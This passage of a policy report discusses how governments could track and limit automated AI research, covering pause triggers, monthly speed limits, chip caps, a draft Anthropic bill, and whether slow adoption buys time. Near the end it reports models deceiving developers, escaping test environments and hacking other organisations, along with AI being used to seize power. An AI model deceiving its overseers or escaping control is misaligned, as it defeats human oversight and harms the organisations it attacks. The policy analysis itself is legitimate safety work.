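The first measure grew about twelvefold in less than a year, but research didn't necessarily become twelve times as fast, because agents may do work that no one would have paid a person to do. Readers therefore need METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace as well as figures like these. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) adds that ordinary capability benchmarks can't show whether automation speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research.

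Companies could publish all of these figures now, and some already publish a few. CSET says the existing evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information". A law could require companies to use the same definitions and report on the same dates, and could penalize false figures. It could also let companies report confidentially, so that officials could see information that Anthropic would not let METR publish.

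### Deciding in advance

Governments can decide faster if they have already set rules for what should happen. Chan and colleagues suggest a speed limit on capability growth, and Ord mentions limits on improvement per month and compulsory pauses when models reach particular levels. Under a pause rule, for instance, officials and the company would agree beforehand on a test and a score that would trigger the pause. When a model reached that score, they would have to check the result but would not need to debate whether to act.

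A monthly speed limit on AI progress would be hard to enforce with today's tests. The uncertainty in Epoch AI's score for GPT-5.5, for example, equalled more than five months of progress, so officials could not tell from public scores whether a company had broken a monthly limit. They could use a longer period or more tests, but either would delay the answer.

Hashim and colleagues explain that the SAFE AI Act would let the government limit either the growth of capabilities or the inputs to developing them, and require a minimum level of human oversight. Officials can measure chips more reliably than capability, but a limit on total chips would not stop progress that came from better algorithms. A limit on the chips a company could use to run AI researchers would more directly restrict the use of AI to improve AI. Inspectors would have to distinguish AI research from serving customers, which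 would probably require access to the company's systems.

A company could adopt a limit or a pause by itself, as Anthropic did for six weeks. It could also build a way to shut down risky experiments, or run its automated research on isolated networks. But a company that slows down alone gives its rivals a chance to overtake it, so a lasting limit would need a law covering all of them, and eventually an agreement between countries.

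At least one proposed law would not let the government block an AI model because of fast progress alone. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would allow a block only if the model posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Independent evaluators would report such a risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

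Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic’s proposed bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. If a government had to wait for an imminent risk before giving an order, it could have very little time to prevent harm during an acceleration. Anthropic calls its proposals sensible, and a narrow power would be harder for a government to misuse.

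### Does slow adoption move the deadline?

Governments might have longer than the timetables suggest if new AI takes years to affect the world. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they argue that human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. A hospital with a much better diagnostic model would still have to test it, retrain staff and decide who is responsible for its mistakes. Twelve months of faster AI progress inside a company might therefore take many years to change medicine, and governments could have time even to pass a new law.

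Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume it will lead to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks that are easy to check and what it can do on open-ended ones. If important parts of AI research are open-ended, that gap would slow both the feedback loop and its effects.

The strongest reply is that some dangers don't depend on customers adopting a model. A model can deceive its developer, or a small group can misuse it, while it is still inside the company. In 2026 models broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations without anyone having to adopt them first. AI companies also adopt their own products unusually quickly. According to ai-monitor, about 30,000 agents work at the same time on Anthropic's internal platform. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that no reliable evidence shows that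 current safety techniques can keep more capable systems safe.

The two sides are partly talking about different harms. Mass unemployment would require employers to adopt AI, so slow organisational change could delay it by years, but a cyberattack by an escaped model would not require employers to adopt anything. AI is also improving fastest at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as hacking, where an attempt to enter a system either works or fails. Slow adoption would therefore give governments more time to act on some harms but not others.

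Slow organisational change also hampers governments, because ministries and legislatures, like hospitals, have to hire people, learn new methods and agree on procedures. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call for institutional reform and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Hospitals that can keep working after a cyberattack and secure software would help even if officials noticed an acceleration too late, but they would help much less if a few people used a company's AI to seize power.
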